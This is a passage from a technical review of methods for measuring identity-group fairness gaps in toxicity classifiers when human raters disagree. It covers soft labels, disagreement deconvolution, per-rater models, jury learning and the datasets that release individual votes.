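To limit the true-positive gap at the lowest cost in accuracy, the method gives each group its own cutoff:

tₐ = 1 / (2 − sₐλ/π₁ₐ)

Here sₐ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and π₁ₐ is the share of the whole dataset that is both positive and in group a. The algorithm tries values of λ, halving the search range each time, until the gap reaches the chosen limit. Repeating this for many limits gives a curve of the lowest possible error for each gap.

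If we treat the vote fractions in the four-rater example as exact probabilities, the lowest possible error rates are 9% for group A and 3.5% for group B. The true-positive rates are again 80% and 73%. A site could close this gap without losing accuracy by leaving up roughly a quarter of the comments about group A that split the raters two against two, because either decision on such a comment is wrong half the time.

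Real toxicity votes violate two assumptions of the method. It assumes that soft labels vary continuously, but four raters can produce only five values, so closing the gap exactly would require a random draw like FairCrowd's. It also assumes that the soft labels are correct. For a comment that splits the rater pool evenly, min(c, 1 − c) is 0.5, but its average when calculated from four random votes is 0.31, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Sharma and colleagues tested the method on images, incomes and simulated data, but left a version for noisy soft labels to future work. The curve is a useful benchmark for a classifier's gap, which has to be measured separately.

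### Correcting scores for disagreement

Raters sometimes vote by mistake, and soft labels count those votes like any others. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to remove the mistakes and keep the real disagreement. They compare a classifier's decision with each rater's "primary label", the answer the rater would give most often if asked repeatedly.

1. Find cases where the same person rated the same comment more than once. Jigsaw's data contain about 100,000 such ratings. If raters contradict themselves in a share r of cases, the probability p that a vote differs from the rater's usual answer follows from r = 2p(1 − p).
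2. Correct the vote fraction to (q − p)/(1 − 2p), and set it to 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. Estimate p separately for comments with similar levels of disagreement.
3. Draw about ten votes per comment from the corrected fractions, and score the classifier's decision against each of them.

Where about 60% of raters vote toxic, they contradict themselves 29% of the time, so p is 17.6%. The correction moves a vote fraction of 0.6 only to 0.65, so most of the disagreement remains. But with p at its average of 12%, the correction erases a single toxic vote out of ten, even if it came from the only rater who recognised a coded insult.

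The drop in AUC that the paper is known for, from 0.95 to 0.73 on Jigsaw's task, compares two different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published score, and the 0.73 is the corrected score of a hypothetical classifier that predicts every majority label perfectly. For one real classifier, the correction lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.726 and the true-positive rate from 83% to 50%. The size of the drop depends on the estimate of p. The hypothetical classifier's AUC is 0.70 with no correction for slips, and 0.81 when p is estimated from patterns in the votes instead of repeated ratings.

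The true-positive rate fell because, without any correction, only 41% of toxic votes went to comments that the majority called toxic. Yue's average rates for a single rater imply almost the same figure, 43%.

AUC falls partly because the predictions are yes-or-no. A yes-or-no prediction with a true-positive rate of 49% cannot have an AUC above 0.75, even with no false positives. In the four-rater example, predicting the majority label for comments about group B gives an AUC of 0.85 against the individual votes, while ranking the same comments by vote fraction gives 0.98. Gordon and colleagues have good reason to score single decisions, because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. But the result is of little use for judging a site that uses scores to decide which comments a moderator sees first.

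They did not calculate gaps between identity groups. That would require enough repeated ratings of comments about each group, and the corrected gap would still depend on how much raters disagree about those comments.

### One output per rater

A classifier can also learn from rater disagreement. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a classifier with a shared language model and a separate output layer for each rater. Each output layer learns only from its rater's votes. A majority vote of the outputs gives a single decision, and users can apply a different rule without retraining.

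On 27,665 posts from Gab with 18 raters, this approach raised F1 against the majority label from 57.3% to 59.5%. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but the true-positive rate fell from 69% to 60%. Training took only 9% longer than ordinary training, whereas separate models for each rater took almost eight times as long and did worse.

Some of the improvement may be a reduction in identity bias. The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts, and the ordinary classifier had wrongly flagged 58% of these, mostly posts that contained slurs or the names of social groups. However, Davani and colleagues did not compare identity groups, and any classifier that flags fewer posts will make fewer such mistakes. A clearer benefit is that the spread of the outputs predicted disagreement among raters better than standard measures of confidence did, so a site could use it to choose posts for human review.

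The method works less well when positives are rare. In a second dataset, 82 raters labeled Reddit posts for six emotions, and on average they marked each emotion as present in only 1.6% to 4.0% of the posts they rated. Some raters had no positives in the training data. The per-rater model beat the ordinary one on two of the six emotions, or on four after the researchers removed raters with fewer than 1,000 ratings. Most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

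Civil Comments would be harder still. About 2,500 of its comments mention transgender people. If these got the average number of votes, each of the almost 9,000 raters judged only two or three of them on average, far too few to learn how an individual rater judges such comments.

*Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022) found little benefit from alternatives to majority labels on a much larger dataset. The study trained classifiers for "marginally abusive" tweets on about 380,000 examples. Only 2.5% of the test labels were positive, so it used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUC to false alarms when positives are rare. Majority labels scored 0.685, Dawid-Skene 0.686, and two per-rater models 0.682 and 0.676. These differences were not significant. Replacing majority labels with soft ones in training added about 0.002.

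The comparison favours majority voting, because the test labels were majority votes too. It still shows that a company with plenty of data may gain nothing on its usual score from per-rater models. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag leave to future work whether such models would reduce bias.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that clustering raters who tend to agree and training one output per cluster outperformed both majority-label and per-rater models on several subjective tasks. Pooling votes gives each output more positive examples to learn from, which could explain part of the improvement. But a cluster of raters who vote alike need not correspond to any demographic group.

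### Hateful or merely offensive

On HateXplain, a per-rater model widened the accuracy gap between unanimous and disputed posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found that classifiers trained on majority labels and on soft labels were both 22 points less accurate on disputed posts than on unanimous ones. A model with separate outputs for 106 raters was right on 83% of unanimous posts and 55% of disputed ones, a gap of 28 points. For disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", its accuracy was 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for the classifier trained on majority labels.

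The model did become less confident when it was wrong. On posts that divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence in its mistakes was 0.50, down from 0.71 with majority labels. That could help a site that sends uncertain cases to moderators.

This is a difficult test for a method meant to preserve minority views, because the researchers averaged the raters' outputs and apparently scored the result against the majority label. With only three raters, the majority label on a disputed post depends partly on chance, which limits how accurate any classifier can be. Soft labels may also help models predict how votes are distributed, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that models trained on soft labels did this substantially better than models trained on majority labels.

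For 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in HateXplain's test set, raters disagreed only over whether the post was "hateful" or "offensive". The paper attributes this to different personal thresholds for hate. As evidence, it shows that pairs of raters who chose different labels often highlighted the same words as their reason. In 73% of these pairs, the highlights had an overlap of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of these raters had probably read the post carefully.

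The paper's significance test supports a different claim, that raters disagree more often about offensive posts (68%) than about hateful (51%) or normal ones (36%). Some of that disagreement is expected, because offensive is the middle category and raters can confuse it with the categories on both sides. The finding also matters less for a benchmark with a single toxic label, because hateful and offensive posts would both count as toxic and all 405 posts would become unanimous positives. The paper recommends asking raters to use a graduated scale of harm but does not test whether that reduces disagreement.

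### Predicting how the targeted group would rate a comment

Averaging all raters' scores can override the ratings of the people a comment attacks. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system that predicts those people's ratings using two models. The first identifies the groups that a comment targets. The second predicts how offensive a particular reader would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, based on the reader's demographics and answers to a short survey about online experiences.

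The typical error in predicting the group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the readers. A fairness test could use these predictions as labels, counting a comment as positive if its targets would probably find it offensive. If the predictions are accurate enough, the true-positive rate would then measure how well a classifier protects the people under attack.

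The first model named exactly the right groups for 58% of the 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand. The second model's average error was 0.80, most of a step on the scale, for comments that their targets found at least somewhat offensive. If such errors are more common for one group than another, they can create a gap that the tested classifier doesn't have. The paper's results by rater group don't settle whether this happens, because they list errors above 1.24 for liberal and politically independent raters. Those raters are a large part of the pool, so these figures are hard to reconcile with an overall error of 0.69.

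Few real ratings are available to check the predictions. The system uses the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which five people rated each comment, so about half of the comments have no rating from a group that makes up 13% of the raters.

Collecting readers' details also raises privacy concerns, especially about sexual orientation. Fleisig and colleagues found that three questions, about race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem, worked about as well as the full set of demographics. They recommend using predictions to decide where to collect more ratings from a community, rather than to replace those ratings.

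### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a moderator decide whose judgement counts by specifying traits, such as gender, race or political views, for the seats on a jury, usually of 12. The system draws actual raters with those traits from the dataset and predicts how each would rate a new comment. It repeats the draw, 100 times according to Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), and reports the verdict of the median jury.

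The model's average error in predicting an individual rating was 0.61 on Kumar and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier, which makes the same prediction for every rater, had an error of 0.90. A version that was given the raters' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement.

The ordinary classifier also predicted some groups' ratings less accurately than others. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for jury learning. These gaps are between groups of raters, whereas most fairness benchmarks measure gaps between groups mentioned in comments. A classifier could match Black raters' opinions well on average and still over-flag comments about Black people.

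In a test with 18 moderators, 16 of whom gave usable answers, the share of non-white members in the average jury was 2.9 times that in the dataset. These juries changed 14% of the decisions, enough to alter many true-positive rates. The choice of jury therefore matters as much as the choice of label threshold and allows the same fairness hacking. Fixing the jury before the test would prevent this. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which could help show how fragile a label is.

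Accuracy estimates for narrowly defined jury seats rest on few ratings. The test set contains 54 Hispanic conservative men, and its raters contributed about two ratings each, so the accuracy for this group is based on roughly 120 ratings. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 8% of all ratings were "very" or "extremely toxic". At that rate, about nine of this group's ratings would fall in those two categories.

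### Which datasets release the votes

Threshold sweeps and soft labels work with vote fractions, but the other methods need individual votes. Most of those that analyze groups also need the raters' demographics.

| Dataset | What people rated | Ratings per item | Rater demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1.8 million news comments | Usually 4 | No |
| Goyal and colleagues | 25,500 of those comments | 15, five from each pool | Rater pool |
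| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 social media comments | 5 | Yes |
| HateXplain | 20,148 social media posts | 3 | No |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 | Yes |
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | About 72 | Yes |
| DIVE | 1,000 pairs of prompts and images | About 32 | Yes |

The two DICES datasets record whether people consider a chatbot's replies safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* counts 43,050 ratings in DICES-350, which also has labels from safety experts. For DICES-990, *SimBench* (2025) lists 173 raters from the United States and India. DIVE extends the approach to generated images, and its paper, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), reports low agreement (0.24, where 1 is perfect).

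With 123 raters, chance hardly affects a DICES label, but the precision of a true-positive rate depends mainly on the number of positive items. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,270 positives per group, which is more than the total number of conversations in either DICES dataset. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also note that most DICES conversations did not polarise raters.

Goyal and colleagues' dataset comes closest to what a bias test for toxicity needs. It has 8,500 comments about each of two identities, with separate votes from both groups. If a tenth of these comments are toxic, each identity has 850 positives, enough to detect a gap in true-positive rate of about 6 percentage points.

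### Splitting the raters makes the cells smaller

Even large rater pools contain few people from some groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) tabulates the raters in eight datasets, including 15 Black raters in DICES-990 and seven Middle Eastern raters among the 1,039 in CREHate, a hate speech dataset. DIVE recruited evenly across 30 demographic groups, but each image has only about one rating per group.

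The shortage of toxic examples gets worse when a benchmark splits its votes by rater group. Suppose 1,000 comments mention an identity, 80 of them are toxic, and four raters judged each comment. If 13% of the rater pool shares that identity, then on average only 34 of the toxic comments have a vote from that group, and only seven have two or more. For a true-positive rate of 72%, the margin of error is 10 percentage points with all 80 comments, 15 points with 34 comments, and 33 points with seven.

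Models like those of Fleisig and colleagues or Gordon and colleagues can fill in the missing votes, but a predicted vote isn't new evidence about the group. Treating the predictions as real votes would make the reported margins of error too narrow. It would be safer to correct the predictions with a random sample of real votes from the group, the way Yue's Threadsafe corrects a language model's labels.

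Collecting enough votes is expensive. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) cites advice to use at least 12 to 15 raters per item, from varied backgrounds. Detecting a 5-point gap in true-positive rates requires 15,800 comments per group at a base rate of 8%. That would mean about 63,000 votes per group with four raters per comment, and 190,000 with twelve. Even with twelve randomly sampled raters, a group that makes up 13% of the rater pool would supply only one or two raters per comment on average.
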